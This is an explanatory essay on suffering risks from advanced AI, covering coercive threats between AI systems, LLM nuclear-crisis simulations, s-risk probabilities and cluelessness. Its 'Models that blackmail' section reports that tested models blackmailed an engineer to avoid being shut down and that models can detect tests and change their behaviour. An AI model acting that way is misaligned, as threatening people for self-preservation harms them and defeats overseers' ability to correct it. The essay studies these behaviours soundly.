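Besides rivalry, this kind of threat requires one party that cares about suffering and another that is willing to cause it. Suppose two AI systems dominate the world, and each has the same independent chance of caring. If that chance is 10 per cent, the probability that exactly one of them cares is 18 per cent. The probability rises to 50 per cent if each system has an even chance of caring, and falls back to 18 per cent if each has a 90 per cent chance. On these assumptions, the danger is greatest when developers succeed about half the time in giving their systems humane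 goals. If they nearly always failed, few powerful systems would be vulnerable to this kind of blackmail, though a threatener might still blackmail people for as long as they had something to give.

### Could they bind themselves?

The case that machines could make binding threats is also mostly theoretical. A recent research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that an AI could bind itself by locking a successor into a demand, and that two AIs might both do this because neither can immediately verify what the other has done. Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries make binding commitments, which would help them cooperate but also coerce each other.

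There is a little evidence from people. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats may be more credible if automated systems back them, because people then have less control over what happens. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand", a system for launching a retaliatory strike even if the country's leaders were dead, but kept it secret, so it could hardly have worked as a threat. Still, it shows that a state may build such a machine, perhaps for reasons unrelated to bargaining.

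However, a commitment only helps a threatener if the target can check it. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often badly wrong. Leaders may also be reluctant to give up the option of backing down. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Governments could easily go back on these statements, but the statements are some evidence that they see the danger.

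### What the Cold War and hostage-taking show

The Cold War shows that enormous threats can end in a settlement. In October 1962, after the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, both superpowers prepared for nuclear war. The Soviet Union then withdrew the missiles. In return, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey.

This record is less reassuring than it looks. Payne notes that we can only study crises that ended without nuclear war, so the norm against using the bomb may be weaker than it seems. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the world would still have had about a 45 per cent chance of avoiding one for 80 years. The record is much better evidence against a 5 per cent annual chance, because the world would then have had less than a 2 per cent chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long.

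An overview by the Center on Long-Term Risk adds that conflict can start regardless of what either side demands, because a side that can't see the other's actions clearly may punish an attack that never happened. In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. A machine with irrevocable orders to retaliate might have acted on the report.

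Nuclear threats between superpowers differ from the AI case in two ways. A superpower that carried out its threat would probably have been destroyed as well, while an AI that carried out a threat to torment simulated people might lose only the electricity needed to run them. The superpowers also threatened to kill, and although a nuclear war would have caused terrible suffering among the survivors, neither side needed that suffering to make its threat work.

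Hostage-takers usually have less to lose by carrying out a threat, and they do so more often. In 2014, the Islamic State group held Western hostages together in Syria. It released many of the continental Europeans, reportedly for ransoms, and killed several Americans and Britons whose governments refused to pay. The killings were also propaganda and a response to American air strikes, so we can't tell from them how much the refusals mattered. But a known policy of refusal did not protect people who were already captives.

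A closer parallel comes from Egypt's Sinai peninsula, where traffickers held Eritrean refugees for ransom in the years around 2012. They tortured their captives while relatives listened on the phone, and demanded tens of thousands of dollars. This is good historical evidence that people will inflict severe suffering to extort money from those who can't bear it, even if they don't want the suffering for its own sake.

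But the traffickers had to find, feed and guard every victim, and their income depended on what poor families could borrow. They could not have tortured a billion people, and would have gained nothing by it. An AI that could copy its victims would not face the same practical limits, but it would gain from torture on that scale only if its target had something vast to give up.

### Simulated nuclear crises

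Experiments with AI models mainly bear on whether bargains between machines would fail. In Payne's simulation, three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The program occasionally replaced a model's action with a more violent one to imitate an accident, and notified only that model.

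At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions, and after only 18 per cent of those that involved using the weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession available. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme strike or warning, which an accident escalated to all-out war.

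These results fit the claim that AI systems may answer threats with more threats. But the games pushed the models towards conflict. Every game had a winner, and players in some scenarios were told that their opportunity might not come again. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models and won six of its eight games with a deadline, which suggests that the setting matters at least as much as the model. Payne admits that the deadlines came with different stories, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change.

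A larger study found much less nuclear use. Jensen and colleagues gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model could choose not to escalate, or to threaten or use either conventional or nuclear force. The share of answers that were nuclear threats or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time, and it also chose no escalation most often.

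The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so 21 games are far too few to establish how a model typically behaves. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) points out that Payne's games were all in English. Jensen and colleagues cite its finding that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese.

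Earlier experiments gave similarly mixed results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, in which every model escalated at first, but peaceful actions were more common than hostile ones and nuclear attacks were rare. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) doesn't claim that models in such games behave as human leaders or states would. They don't need to for the results to be relevant to s-risks, but the results would have to carry over to future systems with real power, and nobody knows whether they will.

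Two test settings from 2023 record harm to others more directly. MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text adventures that scores how much a player harms and deceives other characters. Welfare Diplomacy changes the board game Diplomacy so that players gain by looking after their own people instead of building armies. Language models of that time achieved high welfare in it, but an aggressive player could easily exploit them. Those models are now obsolete. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists both settings and Payne's simulation as places to test how newer models bargain.

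Simpler programs provide cleaner evidence that bargaining is harder than cooperation. The Center on Long-Term Risk's overview describes tests of LOLA, a learning algorithm that takes account of how the other player will learn. Copies trained in separate runs did well together in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. They often failed in a game similar to one where two people want to go to a concert together, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. They failed because they had learned different reasonable ways to settle the choice. Copies trained together didn't have this problem, so a developer who only tested a system against itself could easily miss it.

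### Models that blackmail

In tests from 2025, AI models made threats without being told to. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed each model in a fictional company where an engineer was about to take it offline and replace it. The model also knew that the engineer was having an affair. Fortune (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96 per cent of the time, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta 80 per cent, and DeepSeek-R1 79 per cent.

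These models had no evident wish to hurt the engineer, but they found something he cared about and used it to threaten him, which is the most important step in the argument about threats. However, the scenario was artificial, and the threatened harm was exposure, not pain. The test also counted a threat alone as blackmail, so it provides no evidence about whether a model would carry out its threat if the engineer refused.

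According to The Jerusalem Post, Anthropic says that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the older models' blackmail to safety training that consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any practice at using software tools. In an unfamiliar situation, those models seem to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and done what an AI in such a story might do.

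In one experiment, showing a model about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant resisted temptation lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the transcripts also explained why the assistant resisted, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. In another experiment, documents about Anthropic's written principles and stories about admirable AI systems lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

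So fairly simple training can greatly reduce the tendency to blackmail, but a good score on the test is weaker evidence than it seems. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenarios similar to the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in it, yet misbehaved far more often than later models in situations very different from the test. Rendall and colleagues add that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour.

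### Why suffering and not death?

If a threatener picks the harm its target most wants to avoid, it may well threaten torment against a target that thinks torment is worse than death. Suppose a humane AI values a happy colony at 100, an empty planet at 0 and a colony in torment at −100. It would lose 100 if a rival killed the colonists and 200 if the rival tormented them. A threat of torment would therefore need to be only half as believable as a threat of death to make the AI give in to the same demand.

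A rival would threaten what its target cares about. If the target were a machine that only cared about paperclips, for example, the rival would threaten to destroy its factories. Torment also takes more effort than killing, because the rival has to keep its victims alive. If it took much more effort, the rival might do better to threaten death.

There are historical examples on both sides. The traffickers in Sinai chose torture, but nuclear powers and most hostage-takers have relied on the threat of death. The experiments provide little evidence either way. In one of Payne's games with a deadline, Gemini threatened to launch its missiles at the other side's cities, while GPT-5.2 tried to limit even its most extreme strikes to military targets. But the models had no option to cause suffering separately from destruction, so the game couldn't show which of the two they would choose.

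### Could anyone create the victims?

If software can feel, a threatener could create victims instead of capturing them, and any civilisation that can collect energy in space could easily run vast numbers of them. The Sun puts out about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If running a mind took 1,000 watts, about fifty times what a human brain uses, a billionth of that output would support 400 trillion minds, almost 50,000 times the present human population.

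Such minds might not feel anything. In *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024) contrast two positions. The first is that consciousness depends on how a system works and not what it is made of, so a machine could be conscious. The second is that only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness depends on metabolism or on particular structures in the brain. They lean towards the first but say that nobody has a reliable way to tell. The evidence is entirely theoretical. If the second position is right, a threatener would have to breed animals or people, which would be slower and take far more resources.

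A threat against artificial minds depends on what the target believes about them, while the suffering depends on what is true. Fernandez and colleagues sort possible futures by these two questions, and the same grid shows when threats would cause suffering:

| | The minds can feel | The minds can't feel |
|---|---|---|
| **The target believes they can** | Threats work, and carrying them out causes suffering | Threats work, but carrying them out hurts nobody |
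| **The target believes they can't** | Threats fail, but people may cause suffering without noticing | Threats fail, and there is no suffering |

If people never come to believe that software can feel, threats to hurt it will be useless, but careless mistreatment will be most likely. Fernandez and colleagues consider the mistaken belief that AI isn't conscious the worst of their four scenarios, partly because it could cause suffering on an unprecedented scale. Convincing people that machines can suffer would therefore reduce the danger of careless mistreatment, but it might increase the danger of threats by giving threateners leverage.

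### Would anybody stop it?

Hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake, which is the best reason to expect someone to step in. A reader of the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2019 preface suggested that even a very small group strongly opposed to suffering could persuade a society that only weakly preferred to allow it, because few people would fight hard against them. Campaigns for animals give this some support, but they have been slow, and factory farming has grown enormously despite them.

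This argument works less well for threats than for suffering that people cause by accident or for a small convenience, because the threatener has a strong reason to continue and may have made itself unable to stop. Only force would help, and a party strong enough to use it would probably not have been threatened. The Sinai traffickers did well in a region where the Egyptian state had little control. Settlements many light-years from their neighbours might be similarly hard to control.

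A war could also kill the people who would have intervened. In one of the Center on Long-Term Risk's scenarios, developers forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval, and a war between AI systems then wipes out humanity. Because no one is left to give approval, the AI has to keep its old values, even when changing them might protect it against threats to what it cares about most.

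### Are threats the largest source?

In 2019, the Center claimed that threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering, without giving an estimate. Its later overview broadened the claim to several kinds of deliberate harm, but assumed that catastrophic conflict between AI systems is likely enough to worry about. Assessing the claim requires comparing threats with other possible causes of suffering.

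**Suffering as a by-product of large projects** requires only that some useful activity involves beings that can suffer and that nobody cares enough to change it. It doesn't require rivals, commitments or failed bargains. The reader who thought that a small group could stop such suffering also pointed out that if an intergalactic civilisation used 0.01 per cent of its resources on simulations of nature or very realistic video games whose characters could suffer, the total would far exceed all the suffering on Earth so far.

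Threats could still cause more expected suffering than by-products, because a threatener chooses the worst harm it can find. Suppose there is a one in a thousand chance that executed threats take up a tenth of a civilisation's resources, and a one in ten chance that by-products take up 0.01 per cent. If threats cause ten times as much suffering per unit of resources as by-products do, they account for a hundred times as much expected suffering. If by-products took up 1 per cent instead, the two amounts would be equal. Nobody knows any of these numbers even roughly, so either amount could easily be the larger.

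**Spite and sadism** would also lead an agent to inflict the worst harm it can, even if no bargain has failed. The Center on Long-Term Risk lists several ways evolution may have led people to value harming others. A desire to punish keeps others in line. A reputation for hurting opponents even at a loss to oneself can win disputes. Harming outsiders may benefit one's own group, and harming a competitor can improve one's relative position.

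The last of these depends on how many competitors there are. Suppose two agents each have 10 units of a resource, and the one with the larger share gets copied. If one spends 1 unit to destroy 3 of the other's, it has 9 against 7, and its share rises from 50 to 56 per cent. In a group of a hundred such agents, the same act would lower its share from 1 per cent to about 0.9. So this kind of spite should be more of a worry when training pits a few AI systems against each other than when it involves a large population.

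An AI could plausibly acquire a wish to harm this way, but the evidence comes from evolutionary theory, not from tests on machines. The Center considers it an open question how an AI would come to prefer the kinds of harm that cause vast suffering. A system that had learned to damage its competitors' position could do so by destroying their property, without causing vast suffering. Human rulers are more worrying in this respect because some have enjoyed cruelty, though none has had the means to practise it on a cosmic scale.

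**Near misses** could happen when designers almost succeed in giving an AI a humane goal. An AI with a goal unrelated to human values has no use for people, but one whose goal was to preserve human life, regardless of how people felt, might keep them alive in misery. A researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk mentions very bad near misses as a possible danger of trying to align AI with human values.

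A small accident of this kind happened at OpenAI in 2019. Researchers were training a language model to write text people liked when a bug reversed the sign of its reward. The model still wrote fluent English, but it produced the kind of text people had rated worst. The team was asleep during training and found the problem only after it had finished. No one was hurt, and developers would have more reason to check a powerful system before relying on it. But the accident shows that a system has to contain a good description of what people want before an error can make it pursue the opposite.

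Of these causes, by-products seem to have the best evidence, because people already cause enormous suffering by raising animals for food. Threats have a clear mechanism and historical examples, but the examples are small and the mechanism works only if every premise in the chain holds. The arguments for spite and near misses are mainly theoretical. The Center's claim that threats may be among the largest sources is reasonable, since so few candidates exist and none can be ruled out, but the evidence doesn't justify the stronger claim that they are the largest.

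### Would an indifferent AI simply kill us?

Many people who worry about AI expect it to kill people. Rendall and colleagues say that the main danger from a superintelligent system is that it would harm people in pursuing its goals, for example by using up resources they need, rather than out of hostility. They quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with engineers who have nothing against ants but flood an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. Such a system would have no reason to keep people alive and in pain, because people take up space and might interfere.

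This is a strong argument about what would happen to humans if a single indifferent system took over, and extinction does seem much more likely than torment in that case. But like Yudkowsky's argument about simple goals, it is a weaker reason to rule out suffering as a side effect.

It also reveals little about a world with several powers, where a humane rival would give an indifferent AI a motive to threaten suffering. However, an indifferent AI that could take what it wanted without bargaining wouldn't need to threaten anyone.

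Someone who accepts all this could still reasonably work on other problems. One reader of the 2019 preface thought its agenda made sense for people who believe s-risks matter overwhelmingly more than extinction. For everyone else, he expected other technical research to do more good, because an AI that doesn't care about us seemed to him a more likely failure and an easier one to prevent. Another reader replied that some of the same research would help with that failure too. For instance, people will have to supervise AI systems and decide when to believe their promises even if nobody threatens to cause suffering.

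## Are these scenarios too speculative to guide choices?

Someone could accept every argument so far and still think it foolish to spend money on such remote dangers. People who call them "speculative" may mean any of these things:

- Nothing like them has ever happened.
- They need too many things to go wrong together.
- They are so unlikely that a sensible person would ignore them, however bad they would be.
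- Nobody can tell whether anything we do now makes them more or less likely.

A good estimate of the probability of an s-risk would resolve most of these complaints, but not the one about the effects of our actions. A donor could know the exact probability and still have no idea whether her gift would raise or lower it.

### What an empty record can show

If conditions stay the same and an event hasn't happened in n trials, a statistical rule of thumb gives about 95 per cent confidence that its chance per trial is below 3/n. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old and has never caused an s-risk, which suggests a chance of less than 1 in 100,000 a year. That estimate could be far too low if conditions change. In 1944, the same rule would have given the same tiny chance of an atomic attack in 1945, the year the United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

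An empty record is therefore much better evidence about old dangers, such as asteroids and volcanoes, than about dangers that depend on new inventions. Even for old dangers, it may make our survival look more likely than it was, because nobody would be here to study the record if humanity had died out. The absence of past s-risks isn't biased in this way, because people could have lived through one.

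Another method is to extrapolate from smaller disasters. *Can a conflict cause human extinction?* takes the worst tenth of years for war deaths, in which between 0.175 and 0.63 per cent of humanity died, and fits 111 kinds of curve to them. Killing everyone would take about 159 times the toll of the worst of those years, so the estimated probability of extinction depends on how fast the curve falls beyond the data. If the probability halves each time the toll doubles, a year in which war kills everyone is 159 times rarer than one as bad as the worst on record, but if it falls to an eighth with each doubling, such a year is about 4 million times rarer.

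For suffering, the nearest thing to such a series may be the number of farmed animals. On DiGiovanni's figures, people killed about seven times as many land animals for meat in 2020 as in 1970. That growth rate, about 4 per cent a year, shouldn't be projected far ahead. It would multiply the number by a thousand in under 180 years, but the Earth couldn't feed so many animals, and cheap substitutes may end animal farming. Still, the figures show that suffering can grow greatly within one lifetime even though hardly anyone wants it.

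Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* similarly argues that an s-risk would need no new kind of cause, because cruelty, indifference and natural selection have already produced suffering on a huge scale. This history is good evidence that such causes exist, but weaker evidence that they could operate across a galaxy.

The lack of a track record also counts against much of the work on extinction. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that forecasts of extinction by a rogue AI accumulate unknowns so quickly as they reach further ahead that planning around them is impractical. An engineered pandemic that killed everyone would be unprecedented too. Someone who funds work on these dangers can't dismiss s-risks merely because they have never happened, though she can reasonably say that they are further from anything we have observed.

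In his talk for the Foundational Research Institute, Daniel warns against trusting the feeling that s-risks are absurd. Psychologists have found that people judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can recall an example, so they may underestimate events that have no precedent. The same bias can lead people to overestimate s-risks if they have just watched Greta's ordeal in *Black Mirror*, because the fictional example comes easily to mind.

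### Multiplying the links

If each of the six premises behind the threat scenario has an even chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is about 1.6 per cent. If each has a 20 per cent chance, it is about 0.006 per cent. Multiplying like this is a useful check on a detailed story, which can be very unlikely even when every step sounds reasonable.

The calculation works only if each figure is the chance of a premise *given that the earlier ones are true*. People often judge each premise by itself, which can go badly wrong when several premises have a common cause. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that hostile powers race to build AI with few safeguards. In that case each premise has an 80 per cent chance, and otherwise each has a 5 per cent chance. Taken alone, then, each premise has a chance of

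0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 20 per cent

But the chance that all six premises are true is about 0.2 × 0.8⁶, or 5.2 per cent. That is more than 800 times the 0.006 per cent we get by treating them as independent.

Dependence between premises can also lower the probability that all of them are true. For example, machines that can commit to carrying out threats may also be able to commit to keeping bargains, which would make bargaining less likely to fail. Suppose two premises each have a 50 per cent chance of being true, but the second has only a 10 per cent chance if the first is true. The chance that both are true is then 5 per cent, rather than the 25 per cent it would be if they were independent.

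The total may also be higher because an s-risk could happen in several ways. The Center for Reducing Suffering points out that even if digital minds turned out to be impossible, people could still farm animals on a vast scale or live under a permanent tyranny. Ten independent routes with a 1 per cent chance each would give a 9.6 per cent chance that at least one happens.

However, the routes are unlikely to be independent. Suppose all ten require humanity to settle space, which has a 10 per cent chance, and each then has an independent 10 per cent chance. Each route still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls to about 6.5 per cent, and adding more routes that require settling space could never raise it above 10 per cent. Adding up routes also combines very different outcomes, so a total that includes Daniel's mostly happy universe doesn't measure the chance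 of universal torment.

We also don't know how likely each link is. Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues that an average is misleading when the estimate for each link could be wrong by a factor of ten or more. Suppose each of the six links is equally likely to have a 10 per cent chance or a 90 per cent chance. The average result is still 1.6 per cent. But in about two-thirds of cases the chance of all six is below 0.1 per cent, and more than half of the average comes from the one case in 64 where every link has a 90 per cent chance. A donor who maximises expected value should still use the average, but she should also think the true risk is probably much smaller.

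Multiplying the probabilities of many steps doesn't always give a small number. Joe Carlsmith used this method to estimate the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe and arrived at more than 10 per cent. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, reviewers who used the same framework reached different probabilities. Splitting an estimate into steps makes it easier to see where people disagree, but the result still depends on how accurate the probability of each step is.

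### Pascal's mugging

Even if an estimate is correct, the probability might be too small to act on. Yudkowsky named this worry "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, and Bostrom later turned it into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him generously the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger keeps raising his offer until Pascal hands over the wallet in return for a promised 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Even if there is only a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger is honest, the promise is worth 100 happy days in expectation.

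The philosopher Bradley Monton gives a version closer to s-risks, in which a stranger hands you a baby and says that torturing it will prevent an enormous amount of suffering in a distant galaxy. If you decide by multiplying probabilities by stakes, the stranger can persuade you to torture the baby by naming a large enough amount of suffering.

One answer is that a promise becomes less believable as it grows. If the chance of receiving N happy days is never more than 1/N, no promise is worth more than one happy day in expectation. The economist Robin Hanson suggested that such a penalty makes sense because very few people can be in a position to affect a vast number of others. Yudkowsky objected that we would then have to disbelieve that we were in such a position even given overwhelming evidence. The dispute matters to anyone who hopes that a donation today will affect 10²⁵ future lives.

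Monton (2019) defends the simpler answer of treating sufficiently small probabilities as zero. This protects the wallet and the baby, and people already do something similar when they cross a road without thinking about meteorites. But it's hard to say where the cut-off should be. In the eighteenth century the Comte de Buffon proposed one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. The result can also depend on how we describe a danger. With a cut-off of one in a million, a one in a thousand chance of disaster would matter. But if we split that disaster into ten thousand more specific, equally likely ones, each would have a chance of one in 10 million and we would ignore them all.

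Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, show that the problem goes deeper than the choice of a number. Suppose you have a ticket that is certain to save one life. You can swap it for one that saves ten lives but is 1 per cent less likely to work, and then keep making similar swaps. Each swap looks like a great improvement, yet after 2,100 of them the ticket has less than a one in a billion chance of saving anybody. You can accept every swap, refuse one and give up a vastly larger benefit for a slightly higher chance of success, or deny that a series of improvements has to end in something better.

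Hayden Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, describes another problem with refusing to gamble on tiny chances of enormous value. Suppose someone prefers saving one life for certain to a tiny chance of saving a vast number. If she is unsure enough, in the right way, about how much value the rest of history contains, the gamble can make the overall total more likely to exceed any given level. That seems a decisive reason to take it. But she may also know that if she learned exactly how good life was in ancient India, she would prefer saving the one life, whatever the answer. To avoid this conflict, she would have to let her choice depend on lives she can't affect.

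These problems count against any sharp cut-off, though many people will reasonably accept them rather than give a stranger their wallet. The dispute matters for s-risks only if their probabilities are small enough to ignore.

### Are the probabilities that small?

Few people have given figures for how likely s-risks are. In his talk for the Foundational Research Institute, Daniel argues that they are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI, because they require only technologies that people worried about AI already expect, namely superintelligent AI and artificial minds that can feel. He contrasts this with Pascal's original wager about God, where nothing shows that one kind of hell is more likely than a rival kind. But relying on the same technologies doesn't make two outcomes similarly likely, because an s-risk also requires someone to use those technologies in a way that causes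 vast suffering.

DiGiovanni gives two general reasons to think s-risks are very improbable: there is no direct evidence for them, and most intelligent agents have goals other than increasing suffering. The one in 10 million chance that Pettigrew gives a long, miserable future is an assumption he made for his model. The Center for Reducing Suffering thinks nobody can calculate a precise probability for s-risks, but that it is unreasonable to treat the chance as negligible.

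Estimates of whether settling space would create more suffering than happiness vary widely. In one online exchange, a participant put the chance at only 1 per cent, while giving a 99 per cent chance that settlement would increase the total amount of suffering. Another put the chance of more suffering than happiness at slightly under 50 per cent, because he was unsure whether a random collection of minds would be happy on balance, and because a powerful few have so often ruled many others without caring about their welfare. Brian Tomasik, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, thinks space settlement is more likely to increase total suffering than to reduce it, even if human values guide it. If settlement spread widely, such an increase could easily count as an s-risk on Daniel's definition, even in a mostly happy future. So someone can consistently give a high probability to s-risks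 in general and a very low one to futures worse than extinction.

None of these figures comes from a tested method, but they are far higher than the odds in Pascal's mugging. The threat scenario alone would have less than a one in a billion chance only if its six premises averaged about 3 per cent each or less. That seems too low for some of them, such as the existence of rivals. The whole category would therefore be hard to dismiss on the ground that its probability is minute.

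The chance that one person's contribution prevents an s-risk may be far smaller than the chance of the s-risk itself. Suppose an s-risk has a 1 per cent chance of happening, and £1 billion of work would cut that chance by a tenth. On average, each £1,000 lowers the chance by one in a billion. A donor who ignored anything below one in a million would keep her money, but a government with the full £1 billion would spend it under the same rule. The same problem arises for donations to prevent extinction and for votes in a large election. If we use a cut-off at all, it seems better to apply it to the combined effect of everyone's efforts than to conclude that none of them should bother.

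### Cluelessness

All these calculations assume that the donor's money moves the risk in the right direction. Greaves questioned such assumptions in *Cluelessness* (2016). If you help someone across a road, you delay a few drivers, which eventually changes who meets whom and which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but this is no more likely if you help than if you don't, so Greaves thinks we can treat such effects as cancelling out.

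Greaves worries about cluelessness in other, harder cases, where we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions. Saving children from malaria may make a population larger or smaller in the long run, and either change might help or harm later generations. These reasons don't obviously balance, and we may have no idea how to weigh them.

Efforts to reduce s-risks can easily have such mixed effects. DiGiovanni notes that if people come to care about more kinds of minds, future civilisations might create more of these minds because they value their lives, and some of those lives could be miserable. Suppose that without a campaign, a trillion artificial minds would exist and 2 per cent of them, or 20 billion, would suffer. The campaign halves the share that suffer, but the total number of minds ends up anywhere between one and four trillion, so between 10 and 40 billion suffer.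 The campaign does good if the number of minds less than doubles and harm if it more than doubles, and a donor may have no grounds for thinking any part of that range more likely than another.

In 2023 DiGiovanni suggested two ways to deal with this problem. We could look for *persistent states*, such as a permanent world government or an AI with fixed goals, which might last for a very long time. To improve the distant future, we would then only have to predict which of these states our actions make more likely in the near term. Or we could put later generations in a better position to reduce s-risks, since they will know more than we do.

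*Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), by the same writer, is much less hopeful. Nobody has thought of all the relevant futures, many remain unimagined, and even those we can name are vague. "Misaligned AIs take over", for example, covers many very different worlds, some perhaps far better than others. DiGiovanni concludes that an action's expected value under unawareness is a range rather than a single number. One action is better than another only if its expected value is higher under every reasonable way of filling in the details, and he thinks no action passes this test.

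DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, breaks the argument into three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another out of impartial concern for everyone, we need grounds to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such grounds.
3. Our understanding is in fact that coarse for any pair of actions.

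It follows that impartial concern never justifies preferring one action to another. This is awkward for DiGiovanni, who has also written a guide to reducing s-risks, because the case for that work requires us to be able to improve the long-term future predictably. Persistent states don't solve this problem if we can't tell which of them are better, or whether our efforts would lead to the good ones. Even saving money or doing research might lead us to choose a worse project later than we otherwise would have. The argument doesn't favour work to prevent extinction either, since it applies to every attempt to improve the world as a whole. DiGiovanni adds that we would still have reasons to be honest and compassionate.

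### Replies to the argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni argues that not knowing the direction of an effect is different from knowing that it is zero. The argument responds to the common claim that the possibilities we haven't thought of should cancel out because we don't know their direction. If you discovered a new danger in a project, you would probably change your mind about what else you had missed, and you would no longer expect the unknown possibilities to cancel out.

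Others argue that our judgement only has to be slightly better than a coin toss. That would be enough if we had evidence that our judgement is even that good. People can test their forecasts about the next few years, but nobody has checked a forecast of an action's total consequences. Our guesses might also be biased by which possibilities occur to us, perhaps because they are interesting.

Richard Ngo objects that we face the same difficulties in ordinary life, where we aren't clueless. Nobody can list everything that might follow from taking a job, yet people can have good reasons to take one. DiGiovanni replies that in simpler cases we understand the main causes and have a record of success, but when we try to help the whole universe, we have repeatedly discovered considerations that reverse our conclusions. On this view, we are clueless when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about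 missing details. This test is sensible, but deciding whether a choice is arbitrary takes the same sort of judgement that the argument gives us reason to distrust.

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* points out that we might learn what a better-informed evaluator would conclude without working through the consequences ourselves. For instance, a patient can have good reason to follow a doctor's advice without understanding it. But it is hard to find an adviser on the far future with a record comparable to a doctor's.

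A more radical reply is to stop trying to add up all of an action's effects. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* recommends beginning with the reasons for and against particular actions. A related proposal is to set aside the effects we are clueless about and act on the rest. On this view, we should still make a donation that saves a child's life even if we can't tell how it will affect the next million years. This preserves much of ordinary morality, but it may not help s-risk work, because the main benefits of that work are among the effects we would set aside. DiGiovanni thinks people who take this view should arguably turn to causes that help in the near term. Someone who cares most about suffering might then work on factory farming.

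For s-risks, the reply from everyday life seems the most promising, because it allows for some long-term projects being better understood than others. A narrow measure with few side effects would be easier to defend than a campaign to change what everyone values. But its supporters would still have to show that they understand its effects well enough, and a large estimate of the suffering at stake isn't evidence that they do.

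### What should change our minds

An observation should raise someone's estimate of the chance of an s-risk if it is more likely in a world headed for one than in a world that isn't. An estimate of 1 per cent should rise to about 3 per cent if the observation is three times as likely in a world headed for an s-risk, and fall to about 0.3 per cent if it is a third as likely. The table lists some observations that could change the estimate.

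| Question | Should raise the estimate | Should lower it |
|---|---|---|
| **Do powerful rivals coexist?** | Several AI systems with opposed aims stay close in power for years | Their aims converge, or a humane coalition gains a secure lead |
| **Do AI systems carry out threats?** | They follow through after a refusal, even at a loss to themselves | They reliably refrain, including in situations unlike their training |
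| **Can software suffer?** | A well-tested theory of consciousness implies that it can | Strong evidence shows that feeling requires a living body |
| **Is suffering useful?** | Minds that suffer do some valuable work better | Designers can remove suffering at almost no cost |
| **Do people stop cheap-to-avoid harm?** | Factory farming persists after substitutes become as cheap and as good | It declines quickly once they do |

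Some of these observations would affect only certain kinds of s-risk. The rise of a single dominant AI, for example, would reduce the risk of suffering from threats but not the risk of suffering as a by-product. Several of the questions could have answers within decades, well before anyone settles another star system.

Cluelessness is harder to test, but DiGiovanni suggests that researchers could start by comparing forecasting methods across fields that differ in how often people have overturned their main assumptions. If some methods worked even where this happened often, we would have a little more reason to trust them about the far future. If none did, the case for suspending judgement would be stronger.

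## Can anything be done about these risks now?

There is a strong case that even donors who take s-risks seriously should wait before funding work on them. The dangers mostly depend on machines and civilisations that don't exist yet. By the time they do, people will know far more about them, and may have AI advisers that understand bargaining better than anyone alive today. Work done now may address the wrong systems, or even do harm, for example by teaching machines a way of bargaining that their rivals learn to exploit.

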